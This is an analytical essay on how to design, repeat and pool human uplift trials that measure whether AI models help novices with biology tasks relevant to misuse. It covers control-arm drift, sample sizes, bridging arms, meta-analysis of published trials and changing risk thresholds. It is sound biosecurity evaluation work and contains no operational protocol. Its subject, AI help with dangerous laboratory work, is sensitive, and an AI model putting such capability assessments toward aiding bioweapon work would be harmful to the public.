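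The control arm changes too. Its results may improve as search engines put AI-written answers above their links and as better teaching videos appear, or get worse because people who are used to AI can struggle without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. People who lost AI help after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The tasks included arithmetic and reading comprehension, and an effect that appears so quickly might fade over eight weeks in a laboratory. *Cyborg evals*, an essay about tests of people working with AI, describes the same problem among programmers, with the example of a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 hours without AI.

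A shift in the control arm's success rate changes the measured uplift, even if the model arm does as well as before. If 15% of people succeed with a model in both trials but the control arm falls from 10% to 7.5%, the risk ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.

The opposite error, which is easier to miss, can occur when every trial gives its control arm the tools in ordinary use at the time, and those tools contain more and more AI. Each trial may then show little uplift even as people's abilities rise. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Interviewees wanted agreed conventions for what a control arm may use. Those would help, but reports should also give the success rate in each arm.

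### Repeating the same protocol

In the simplest design, researchers repeat the trial at regular intervals with the current models, keeping the tasks, the standards for success, the recruitment rules and the training the same. Righetti, writing for METR, proposes laboratory trials "perhaps twice annually and more over time". Each would cover several models, and the results would show whether the benchmarks developers run between trials are a good guide. He thinks the Active Site trial makes later results easier to interpret because it established how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

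Repeated trials show how much people can achieve with the AI of the day. That is useful for judging public risk, since anyone attempting misuse in 2027 will also have the habits and tools of 2027. The trials don't show how much of a change came from the models. Before a release, developers often want to know how well people will do with this particular model after a few years of practice, and repeated trials don't answer that question either. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse the two questions.

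Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring participants' skill with AI at the start, balancing it between the groups and reporting results separately for each skill level. But in 2028 they can't recruit from the population of 2025, and volunteers who have never used a chatbot will be much rarer by then.

### How many people a repeat would need

For a trial that counts successes, an approximate formula for the number of people in each group is

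n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the researchers expect in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Success rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | about 137 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 6.6% and 21.6% | about 80 |
| 15% and 30% | about 118 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the calculation uses the square of the difference. The third row starts from the Active Site control arm's success rate on the core tasks and adds 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A repeat the size of the Active Site trial would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, but would probably miss a smaller one. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues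 discussed with their interviewees, in biology and other fields, had a median total of 110 participants, less than half of what even the first row requires.

Recording partial progress can reduce the number of people needed per group. With an all-or-nothing outcome, someone who failed at the last step counts the same as someone who never started. Suppose researchers record the furthest of five stages that each person reached. On average across the two groups, one person in eight finishes, and the rest are spread evenly over the four earlier stages. Suppose also that the model multiplies the odds of getting past each stage by the same factor, about 1.6, which would raise completion from 10% to 15%. The standard formula for ordered outcomes then gives about 230 people per group instead of 680.

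The Active Site trial gives reasons to doubt the assumption that models help equally at every stage. Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. In cloning, more people reached the milestone with models than without, but slightly fewer finished. In virus production, slightly fewer reached it with models, but more finished. A trial that measured only progress could therefore report uplift on a task where a model had produced no additional successes. Progress is best used as a secondary outcome, registered in advance and reported alongside completion.

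### Continuous recruitment and platform trials

If trials ran every six months, a new model might go untested for most of that time. Righetti suggests in a footnote that if people needed constant evidence, researchers could run a "continuous" trial, recruiting new participants and observing their performance as models come out. Each participant could use a single model throughout, unlike in the Active Site trial.

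Medical researchers have a well-developed version of this idea, the platform trial, in which several treatments share one control group and enter or leave at different times. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a succession of Covid-19 treatments this way. In an uplift study, a computer would randomly assign each new volunteer to one of the groups open at the time, such as internet only or model A. When model B came out, researchers would open a group for it, and they could later close the group for model A. With 137 people per group, testing three models would take 822 people in separate trials but 548 with a shared control group.

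The weakness of a platform trial is that some control participants take part before the newest model enters. In a two-year trial, for example, 10% of the control arm might succeed in the first year and 20% in the second because ordinary search tools have improved. If model B enters at the start of the second year and adds nothing, 20% of its users will succeed as well. Model B would then appear to raise success by a third when compared with all the control participants, who average 15%, but would correctly show no effect when compared with only those from the second year. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising all 153 people in a single batch.

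The safest solution is to compare each model's group only with control participants who joined while that group was open, and so could have been assigned to it. This loses some of the savings. Statisticians can also keep the earlier control participants and adjust for the trend over time, but this assumes that the trend affected every group equally. That is doubtful here, since growing skill with chatbots would help participants who have one but do little for the control arm.

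Laboratory space also limits how quickly volunteers can be enrolled. If a laboratory took 40 new volunteers a month and split them evenly between internet only, an old model and a new one, it would need about ten months to enrol 137 per group, plus eight weeks for the last volunteers to finish their laboratory work. The longest gap between recent Claude Opus releases was 111 days. In that time each group would gain about 49 people, roughly enough to detect a rise from 5% to 24%. Continuous recruitment would therefore give early warning of a very large improvement, but a newer model would be released before the trial could detect a smaller one.

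### Assigning people to an old or a new model

Researchers can remove most of the drift by testing both models at the same time. They recruit one set of people and assign each person at random to the old model or the new one. Both groups then have the same search tools and, on average, the same habits.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design in machine learning, not biology. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR calls a 1.8-fold speed-up.

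A script's running time is an unambiguous measure, and it gives information about every participant, not only those who pass a set standard. But the speed-up depends on how participants' progress slows down. If most of the improvement comes early, even a slightly better result can correspond to several hours of work, so the speed-up might have been quite different if the limit had been four hours or sixteen. The estimate also comes from one script, in a pilot that METR published as a research note with less review than its full research posts.

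Parts of an eight-week laboratory task can be repeated in eight hours. Choosing DNA components, the step at which many Active Site participants went wrong, needs no bench work. Researchers could give novices either an old or a new model and compare how many in each group make a workable choice in that time. Unlike a replay of old transcripts, this would let people ask their own follow-up questions and decide which advice to trust.

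A direct comparison also needs fewer people. Suppose 15% of participants succeed with model A and 30% with model B, as in the invented trials at the beginning. Comparing the models directly takes about 118 people per group, or 235 in total. Comparing the uplift found in two separate trials, each with a control arm in which 10% succeed, takes about 180 people in each of four groups, or 720 in total, and also assumes that only the model changed between the trials.

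Comparing two models can't show whether either one helps more than the internet alone. If the old model's advice made participants perform worse, the new model could do much better than the old one and still add nothing to what the internet provides.

### Adding a bridging arm

A bridging arm is a group in the new trial that uses the old model. The new trial then has three groups: internet only, the old model and the new model. The figures below are invented.

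| Group | Success in the first trial | Success in the second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 20% |
| Old model | 15% | 30% |
| New model | not yet released | 40% |

In the bridging arm, the old model's uplift has grown from 5 percentage points to 10, presumably because people have learned to use it better. The new model's uplift is 20 points, so the new model accounts for 10 points of the 15-point rise. Without the bridging arm, researchers might credit all 15 to the new model.

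The bridging arm makes the trial 50% larger, and the split is still imprecise if the groups are small. With 100 people per group, the old model's rise from 15% to 30% has a 95% interval of about 4 to 26 percentage points. The bridging arm also can't show why the old model's result changed, because different volunteers, better habits and easier access to information would all affect the table in the same way.

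The Active Site trial would be awkward to link to later trials, because participants in its model arm used a changing mix of models from three companies. Repeating that arm exactly would require all the models used that summer, introduced in the same sessions. It would be more practical to choose one model now, give it to a separate group in the next trial, and include a group using the same model in later trials.

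### Keeping the old model available

That plan works only if the old model still exists. Developers withdraw hosted models, and they can change a model's safety filters or tools without changing its name. Paskov and colleagues propose that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and give researchers access to older snapshots, in a secure setting if necessary. If a change reaches everyone in a group at once, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, although the trial then measures a changing product. If the change reaches only some participants, the group no longer receives a single treatment.

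Refusals can also distort comparisons between models in uplift studies. Active Site used models without safety classifiers. If a later trial compared one of those models with the public version of a newer one, the difference in refusals could hide an improvement in ability. Researchers therefore need the developer's cooperation to get both models without classifiers.

A model with published weights could be a permanent reference, since researchers can store a copy and run it unchanged for years. It would usually be weaker than the best hosted models, but a bridging arm doesn't need the strongest model. Researchers would also have to preserve its tools and instructions, because a better agent framework would change the reference.

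### Tasks that leak or go out of date

Repeating a trial also requires tasks that remain a fair test. Once a study is published, later models may learn from it, and participants may find it online. Published explanations of what went wrong, like the reanalysis of the cloning task, make this more likely. Participants also can't repeat a task as novices, so *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay mainly about software work, recommends moving people between different tests. Researchers can write new versions of a task, but then they have to show that the versions are equally difficult, for example by giving both to part of the control arm.

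Interviewees also suggested to Paskov and colleagues that organisations build shared libraries of standard tasks. This would save each team from starting again, but widely shared tasks are likely to leak sooner. In biology, there is a further reason to keep some tasks private.

A task can become a poor measure of improvement even if it is kept secret. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* warns that developers train new models on the kinds of work that are easy to grade, so comparing models on such work will overstate their general improvement. METR (2026) argued in May that fixed tasks can also understate improvement. It expects AI to help less with the tasks people did before they had it than with the ones they take on afterwards, because people move towards work where AI is useful. Similarly, an attacker might choose a different route because a new model had made it feasible, and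 a trial that always tests the same route would miss that.

### Control participants who use AI, or refuse to work without it

Leaving out the few control participants who reported using AI did not change any of Active Site's conclusions, but more widespread use would seriously distort a trial's results. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one. If 30% of the control arm secretly uses a model and benefits as much as the model arm, the control arm's success rate rises to 13%. The measured difference then shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the number of people needed in each group to detect it rises from about 196 to about 437. If secret use became more common from one trial to the next, uplift would appear to fall even if the models were no worse.

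Besides the blocking that Active Site used, the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested keeping the two groups physically apart and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they had used AI. Several thought giving participants a reason to comply was more important than monitoring them.

A trial is harder to repeat when some people won't do the work without AI. In July 2025, METR published a trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, a result that surprised both forecasters and the developers. When METR ran a second study, the developers expected more from AI. In the survey that *Cyborg evals* quotes, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) concluded in February that it was probably missing data on the most active users of AI. It had also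 cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* says it is unlikely that anyone will ever repeat the original measurements.

Biology novices have less reason to refuse to take part, because they are trying something new instead of doing their normal job more slowly. Still, those who rely most on AI may be the most likely to turn down a study that could leave them without it for eight weeks, and they may also be the people a model would help most. Higher pay would persuade some of them to join. Comparing an old model with a new one avoids the problem, since everyone gets AI.

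### A schedule that combines the designs

Economists who study AI in poorer countries face the same difficulty. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* argues that randomised trials must change to give lasting answers about a technology that develops and spreads so quickly. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests a cycle that starts with a full trial to establish a baseline. As the product changes, researchers compare versions by giving them to users at random, using quicker substitute measures where necessary. They run another full trial once the product, its users or the world has changed enough.

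Occasional full trials with shorter comparisons between them would suit laboratory biology better than a full trial for every model generation. Each full trial would include an internet-only group, a reference model and the newest model. Between full trials, researchers could run day-long comparisons of old and new models to check whether people now get past particular obstacles. A large improvement would be a reason to bring the next full trial forward.

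Righetti's twice-yearly schedule would be hard to maintain with large enough trials. Dividing Active Site's 153 people among three groups would have left 51 in each. With 137 per group, a trial needs 411 people, so two a year would need 822, over five times as many as Active Site enrolled. Several laboratories could share the work if each assigned its own volunteers to all three groups. If one laboratory tested only the old model and another only the new one, researchers couldn't separate differences between the models from differences between the laboratories.

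## Can different studies be combined into one trend?

The published uplift studies used different tasks, participants and scoring, so a chart of their results against the models' release dates would not show how fast uplift is growing. Meta-analysis, a set of statistical methods for combining studies, can put the results on a common scale, but it can't replace the missing comparisons of different models under the same protocol.

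### How the method works

Researchers first express every result in the same unit, such as an odds ratio. They average ratios on a logarithmic scale, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. They also give more weight to precise studies. A study's weight is

1 / (s² + τ²)

where s is its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved its estimate, and τ (tau) measures how much the true effects differ between studies. If all the studies were estimating one effect, τ would be zero. If the results scatter more than chance can explain, τ is larger, the weights become more equal, and the average describes a mixture of effects.

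Meta-regression fits a line through the results of different studies to test whether effects grow with something that varies between them, such as the model's release date or benchmark score.

### Four studies on one scale

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported one of the largest published effects. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with a group using only the internet. Odds ratios are also available, or easy to calculate, for three studies from earlier sections.

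| Study | Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | All three core laboratory tasks | 0.78 (0.20 to 3.0) | 14% |
| Los Alamos | Laboratory work within two attempts | 2.7 (0.16 to 45) | 4% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Correct answers to biology questions | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 42% |
| AISI | Feasible written protocol | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) | 40% |

A standard random-effects calculation gives an average odds ratio of about 3.4, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 6.1. The two written studies have more than 80% of the weight, so this is weaker evidence of uplift than it appears. Replacing Active Site's core result with its more encouraging one for cell culture leaves the average at 3.4.

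A prediction interval is more informative here because it estimates where the true effect in another study of this kind might lie. It runs from about 0.4 to 30. Consistent with these four studies, the next one could find that a model cuts the odds of success by more than half or multiplies them by 30. The average is therefore of little use for predicting how a new model will affect a novice's success in a laboratory.

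### Why a plot against date would mislead

The wider set of studies is harder to combine, because many of them report marks on a rubric instead of successes.

| Study | What it reports | Who took part | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Rubric score from 1 to 9 | Teams of three researchers | Internet |
| OpenAI (2024) | Rubric scores from 1 to 10 | Biology experts and students | Internet |
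| Meta (2024) | No scores published | Teams of two, with and without training | Internet |
| Anthropic's planning trials (2025) | Rubric score in per cent, and ratios | Groups of about nine hired participants | Basic internet |
| Anthropic's virology trials (2025–26) | Rubric score and number of critical failures | Biologists with PhDs | Internet |
| AISI (2025) | Odds ratio for a feasible protocol | Non-experts | Internet |
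| Los Alamos (2025) | Number who succeeded | Ten laboratory novices | Internet |
| Active Site (2026) | Success rates and risk ratios | 153 laboratory novices | Internet, with AI blocked |
| Scale AI and SecureBio (2026) | Accuracy and odds ratio | 57 novices | Internet |

Statisticians can convert both rubric scores and odds ratios into standard deviations, if they accept some strong assumptions. RAND's 2023 result is then about −0.3, the computer-based study of 2025 models about +0.8, and Active Site's core result about −0.1. A line from RAND to the computer-based study rises by 1.1 standard deviations in two years, but a line from RAND to Active Site rises by only 0.2, although both later studies tested largely the same models. The standard deviations themselves may not be comparable, because RAND's describes teams and the others describe individuals.

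Meta-regression could in principle separate the effect of date from the effects of task, participants, scoring and safeguards. By a common rule of thumb, this would take at least ten studies per characteristic, or about fifty for these five, but fewer than a dozen are public. The characteristics also changed together. The trials of 2023 models all used written plans or answers, and every trial with laboratory work came later. If the task always changed at the same time as the models, their effects can't be separated statistically.

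The order of the studies also depends on whether they are dated by publication or by model release. Los Alamos published its results in December 2025, seven months after Anthropic published its planning trial of Claude Opus 4, but the Los Alamos participants used an older model.

### Ratios, differences and the ceiling

Suppose the average score is 0.37 without a model and 0.64 with one. The ratio is 1.73 and the difference is 27 percentage points. If these were success rates instead of average marks, the odds ratio would be 3.0. A headline writer could therefore describe the same result as a gain of 27, 73 or 200 per cent.

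Choosing between ratios and differences can even change the direction of a combined result. In the Los Alamos pilot, the ratio was 1.33 and the difference was 20 points. In the Active Site trial, the ratio for the core tasks was 0.79 and the difference was −1.4 points. Combining the ratios gives an average of 1.14, slightly in favour of the models, while combining the differences gives −1.0 points, slightly against them.

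This happens because the weights change. A ratio is easier to estimate when success is common, so the ten-person pilot gets about 70% of the weight in the first calculation, compared with 30% for the 153-person trial, but only 2% in the second. Neither average differs significantly from no effect, and the formulas are unreliable with the pilot's five people per group. Still, anyone who saw only one average would get the wrong impression of how settled the question is.

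Ratios also have a ceiling, because nobody can score above 100%. If the control group scores c, the ratio cannot exceed 1/c. Ho and Berg questioned the fivefold limit in Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 for this reason. The control group scored 25%, so the highest possible ratio was 4, if 100% was the maximum score.

The highest possible ratio falls as control groups improve. When the control group scores 37%, the ratio can't exceed 2.7, which is below even the lower limit of 2.8 that Anthropic used in the same trial. A company that kept those limits as its control groups improved would find it harder to classify its models as dangerous. A fivefold threshold can be reached only on tasks where the control group scores 20% or less.

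Differences also have a ceiling, but an obvious one, since a group that starts at 37% can gain at most 63 points. Odds ratios have no ceiling, which makes them convenient for meta-analysis, but people often misread them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported AISI's result as making success "almost five times more likely". AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 means that only if success is rare. If 5% of the control group had succeeded, 20% would have succeeded with a model, which is four times as many. If half had succeeded, 82% would have with a model, which is 1.6 times as many. AISI's summary gives no success rates, so readers can't tell which example is closer to the actual result.

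### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Trials by one organisation should be easier to compare, because the task and rubric can stay the same. Anthropic has the longest public series of such trials. Separately from its planning trials, the company asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete laboratory protocol for a demanding virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which includes 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

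Anthropic published the first three results in November 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score with the model | Ratio to control | Difference (points) | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | 0.40 | 1.32 | about 10 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 1.82 | about 22 | 8.4 |
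| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67 | 1.97 | about 33 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | about 1.4 | about 15 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 0.64 | about 1.7 | about 27 | 4.3 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8%, but the difference grew by half. Each trial had its own control group, and the Opus 4.5 control group scored higher, at about 0.34 compared with 0.27. Anthropic pointed out that this group had four days for the task instead of two. The extra time probably helped both the control group and the group with AI assistance, which would increase the difference and limit the rise in the ratio.

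The last two rows are less certain because they assume a control average of 0.37, which is one reading of a chart in the Mythos Preview card. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives 0.27. The chart also includes the control group from the Opus 4.5 trial, so the two figures may describe different groups. If 0.27 is correct, the ratio for Mythos Preview is 2.4, which is the highest in the series rather than lower than the ratio for Opus 4.5.

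Even a correct reading would leave a wide margin of error, because Anthropic had only six people in that control group. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% margin on the group's average would be about 14 points either way. With that uncertainty alone, the ratio for Mythos Preview could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.8.

Anthropic has also revised its figures. In February 2026, it lowered the average score with Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.61 and the critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6. It didn't explain the change in its account of the trial. Six points is a large revision in a series where one model generation often adds no more than ten or fifteen.

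Critical failures are the better measure of progress because they don't depend on a small control group and they show how far a protocol is from working. The average number fell from 9.6 to 4.3 in a little over a year, though it rose once, with Opus 4.6. The fairest comparison between two generations is probably Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, since both groups had 16 hours of work spread over three days. Their averages were 6.6 and 4.3, but the best protocol in each group had two critical failures, and Anthropic reported that nobody produced a complete protocol.

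Anthropic's standard for concern changed during the series. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it registered that it would treat either a ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal of growing capability. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold, with a ratio of 1.97. In February, after consulting experts, Anthropic replaced the second with a stricter requirement of fewer than 1.8 failures, which it said better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into real work. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, low enough to meet the old failure threshold but not the new one.

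The change is defensible, since a single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, and Anthropic had warned that it might update the thresholds. But a reader who tracks only whether each model crossed the threshold will see no difference between November and April, even though critical failures fell by about a quarter.

Ordering the models by ability instead of date doesn't produce a clear trend either. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test (48.3% against 47.7%), but the people using it did worse than those using Opus 4.5. It also scored lower on one of the two long virology exercises (0.79 against 0.85), which fits the human result better, but with three models and differences this small, the match may be a coincidence.

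### How the series ended

Anthropic did not list the virology protocol trial among its evaluations for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company had been moving towards harder, more open-ended tasks. For Opus 4.6, it asked twenty molecular biologists for novel biological workflows, giving one group a model and the other only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but people using Opus 4.6 did no better than people using Opus 4.5. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists each spent up to 16 hours on a catastrophic scenario, and Anthropic described no control group.

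For Mythos 5, five teams attempted the scenario task, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Their results can't be added to a series based on individuals, because the biologists had help from teammates as well as from the model.

Anthropic considered a different exercise its strongest evidence about Mythos 5. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease, and the other three had generalist biologists. Two of the generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams. The work took 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

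Everyone in this exercise had the model, so the exercise measured whether AI can make up for missing expertise, not how much AI adds. Nobody did the task without AI, so the estimate of working days came from graders' judgment. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two of the six places by chance one time in five.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September with three generalist and two specialist teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. With five or six teams, one unusually able biologist can reverse the order, so this result doesn't show that the newer model is less useful to generalists.

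One human measure that did continue is a rating by experts who probe the model. Since Mythos Preview, they have rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median was 2 for Mythos Preview and, among biology experts, 2 for Mythos 5.1. This suggests little change between April and September, but the scale has only five steps and the panels are small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, including three on chemistry. One of those three gave the model 0, while the other two rated it close to a knowledgeable specialist.

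### AISI's series

AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, using its own private questions. Most of its published series are for models working alone, and it reports them relative to an expert baseline. On open-ended biology questions, models went from about 40% below the experts in 2022 to about 60% above them in 2025. The experts scored 38%, so the models' scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%. On troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, or about 84% compared with 44%. With experts at 44%, a perfect score would be only 127% higher, so this measure will level off as models approach a perfect score, even if they keep becoming more capable.

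AISI's charts also include a line through the best score so far, which can only rise or stay flat. The line is a reasonable way to show what the best available model can do, but it leaves out newer models that score lower than older ones, so progress looks steadier than it was.

The evidence from human studies is much more limited. The odds ratio of 4.7 is a single result, so it can't show a trend. AISI also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked a model. Persistent people may both use the model more and succeed more often, so this link is weak evidence that the model helped. Active Site found no clear link between model use and success in cell culture.

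In October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced ReproBAIT, which tests whether AI agents can recreate specialised biological software when its developers have released only part of the information about it. This matters for misuse because some developers withhold details to keep such tools from spreading. The test has no human participants and its task is not in the 2025 report, so it starts a new series rather than extending the old one. When the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned about AI and biological weapons that month, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) still illustrated the risk with AISI's results from December 2025.

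### The results nobody can see

A meta-analysis can include only the studies that researchers can find. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic. It left out the 2024 trials by OpenAI and Meta, so it appears to cover only newer models.

In medicine, researchers worry mainly that journals prefer positive results, which makes treatments look better than they are. In studies of AI assistance for biological misuse, publication bias could make the effect of AI look either larger or smaller than it is. A developer has a commercial reason to publish a null result, while a safety organisation may get more attention for an alarming one. Organisations also withhold details that could help an attacker, and if they hold back the most worrying results, the average of the published results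 will be too low. Statistical checks for missing studies usually need at least ten studies on the same question, and none of the questions here has that many.

Much of the missing information is not dangerous. Ho and Berg note that system cards omit details, such as the range of possible scores, that would be unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Developers could also publish the number of people in each group, the average and spread of their scores, and the time allowed, without describing the task. For anything more sensitive, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends letting an outside assessor see the private data and publish conclusions. SecureBio has done this for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

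### What can reasonably be pooled

The two studies of non-experts doing written tasks are the most defensible pair to combine. The computer-based study and AISI's protocol study both compared people with and without leading models, and their odds ratios of 4.16 and 4.7 are close. Combining them gives an odds ratio of about 4.4, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.3. This supports the claim that the models of that period helped non-experts a great deal with written biology tasks. The precise figure is less reliable, because answering test questions and writing a protocol are different tasks. It also can't show whether the benefit grew over time, since neither study compared older models with newer ones.

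Researchers should leave laboratory results out of that average. They could combine future repeats of the Active Site trial with the original if the repeats used the same tasks and standards for success. Ideally, they would pool individual participants' records rather than the published ratios, so they could adjust for education, AI experience and time in the laboratory.

Anthropic could improve its own series without recruiting new participants. It already has protocols that biologists wrote with five successive models, as well as protocols from the control groups. Specialists who didn't know which model, if any, each writer had used could grade them all together with one rubric, which would remove any drift in the grading. The control groups' scores would also show how much the number of days and the choice of participants had affected the results, which is the information readers of the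 system cards most lack.

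## Which findings stay valid as models improve?

An old uplift study can be useful even when its results don't fit on a trend line, because only some of its findings depend on the model it tested. A new model has much less effect on findings about people, laboratory work or how to run a trial.

| Finding | What it depends on | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| How often novices succeed without AI | People, teaching materials, equipment | Better videos or equipment, AI answers in ordinary search |
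| Which steps stop people without AI | The task | Simpler equipment or methods |
| How people judge a model's advice | Their knowledge and habits | More experience with AI |
| Lessons about running a trial | The study's design | New ways for participants to reach AI |
| That a model helped | The model, its users and their access to it | Stronger refusals, withdrawal of the model |
| That a model did not help | The model, its tools and its users | A better model, better tools or more skilled users |
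| Which errors models make | The model | Often the next release |
| Which model is best | Every model available at the time | Often the next release |

### What a new model leaves unchanged

The 76 people in Active Site's control arm had no chatbot, so their results don't depend on how good chatbots were in 2025. In cell culture, 49 people got their cells through the first stage, and 42 of them finished the task. In cloning, 18 made at least one of the two products to a looser standard, and 14 finished. Counting dropouts, there were 96 failures across the two tasks, and 85 of them came before these intermediate steps, which shows where beginners get stuck.

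A success rate without AI still depends on who took part. Hong and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% interval 1.2 to 2.9). The participants scored well above the population average, so if the same relationship held at lower scores, an average group without AI might succeed about 35 to 40% of the time instead of 55%. This estimate is crude because only 127 people took the test, and they took it at the end of the trial.

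The baseline can also shift because the internet changes. Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI-written answers that search engines display, so its control group had less help than people searching the web normally could already get in 2025. If a later study leaves those answers in, its control group may do better, even though both studies describe the group as "internet only".

People will probably keep misjudging how much a model's advice helps, even as models change. During the trial, participants without access to the models came to expect more of them, while those with access came to expect less. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so their opinions probably didn't diverge because one group found the work harder. Specialists and forecasters also expected too much of the models, and Hong and colleagues note that forecasters generally overestimate treatment effects in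 social science. But people's judgment may improve with experience. In a Pew Research Center survey that Hong and colleagues cite, 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2025, about double the share in 2023.

Lessons about method should last longest, because they concern what researchers measure. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which components people used as well as which they requested, and this changed the explanation for many of the cloning failures. The same check would be useful with any model. Advice about keeping a control group from using AI will need to be revised more often. Active Site already had to block an AI tool built into Reddit, and more websites are likely to add such features.

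### What goes out of date with the model

Lists of errors usually go out of date quickly, but the way people respond to those errors may not. The imaginary red button at Los Alamos is an example. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a blog post about the pilot, notes that such problems became less common after the researchers switched from a version of ChatGPT with video to o1. The mistake was therefore specific to one system, but the confusion it caused is a more general problem, since someone who has never used a machine can't easily tell whether a button is missing or they have overlooked it.

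Model rankings also go out of date quickly. Active Site chose models from three companies because they had done best on relevant biology benchmarks by mid-2025. A trial starting now would have to choose again. A null result about a named model stays valid longer as a historical fact, but it soon stops describing the models people can use.

### Why positive results last longer

If a model from 2025 helped novices with a task, models from 2026 can probably help with it too. A finding that a model didn't help is mainly evidence about earlier models, because later ones might still help. If novices got no help from o3, for example, they would probably have got none from GPT-4 either, provided the trial was large enough to detect help.

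In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices answered questions far more accurately with the models of 2025 than without them. Newer models are unlikely to have lost the ability to help untrained people with such questions. The study doesn't show that models help with laboratory work, which is a different kind of task.

A newer model may also help people less because they can't get full access to it. Zhang and colleagues found uplift despite the safeguards in place at the time, but developers have since strengthened them. A novice using Claude Fable 5 at its launch, when it blocked almost all biology questions, might have got less help than the participants in the 2025 study, even though the model was much more capable. Developers can also withdraw a hosted model, but not one whose weights people have downloaded.

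The finding that a model helped is more likely to stay valid than the measured size of the effect. Suppose a model really raises success from 10% to 15%, and a trial has 100 people in each group. The observed difference usually has to be about 10 points, twice the true effect, to be statistically significant, so small trials that find significant uplift tend to exaggerate it. The asymmetry also applies only to what people can achieve with a model, not to uplift itself.

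### Can written advice replace practice?

The hardest finding to place is the claim about tacit knowledge, that physical skill limits what any text-based assistant can do for a novice.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defends this claim with evidence from past weapons programmes. Workers at a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received samples and extensive written procedures for an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere, but took five years to produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site required three years of further testing.

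She argues that written procedures always leave out part of what their authors know. Some of that knowledge is unconscious, and some exists only within a team and is lost when the team splits up. An AI model can provide more instructions, but a beginner may not be able to tell which are wrong, and even correct instructions don't provide the skill to carry them out. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its suggestions in a laboratory.

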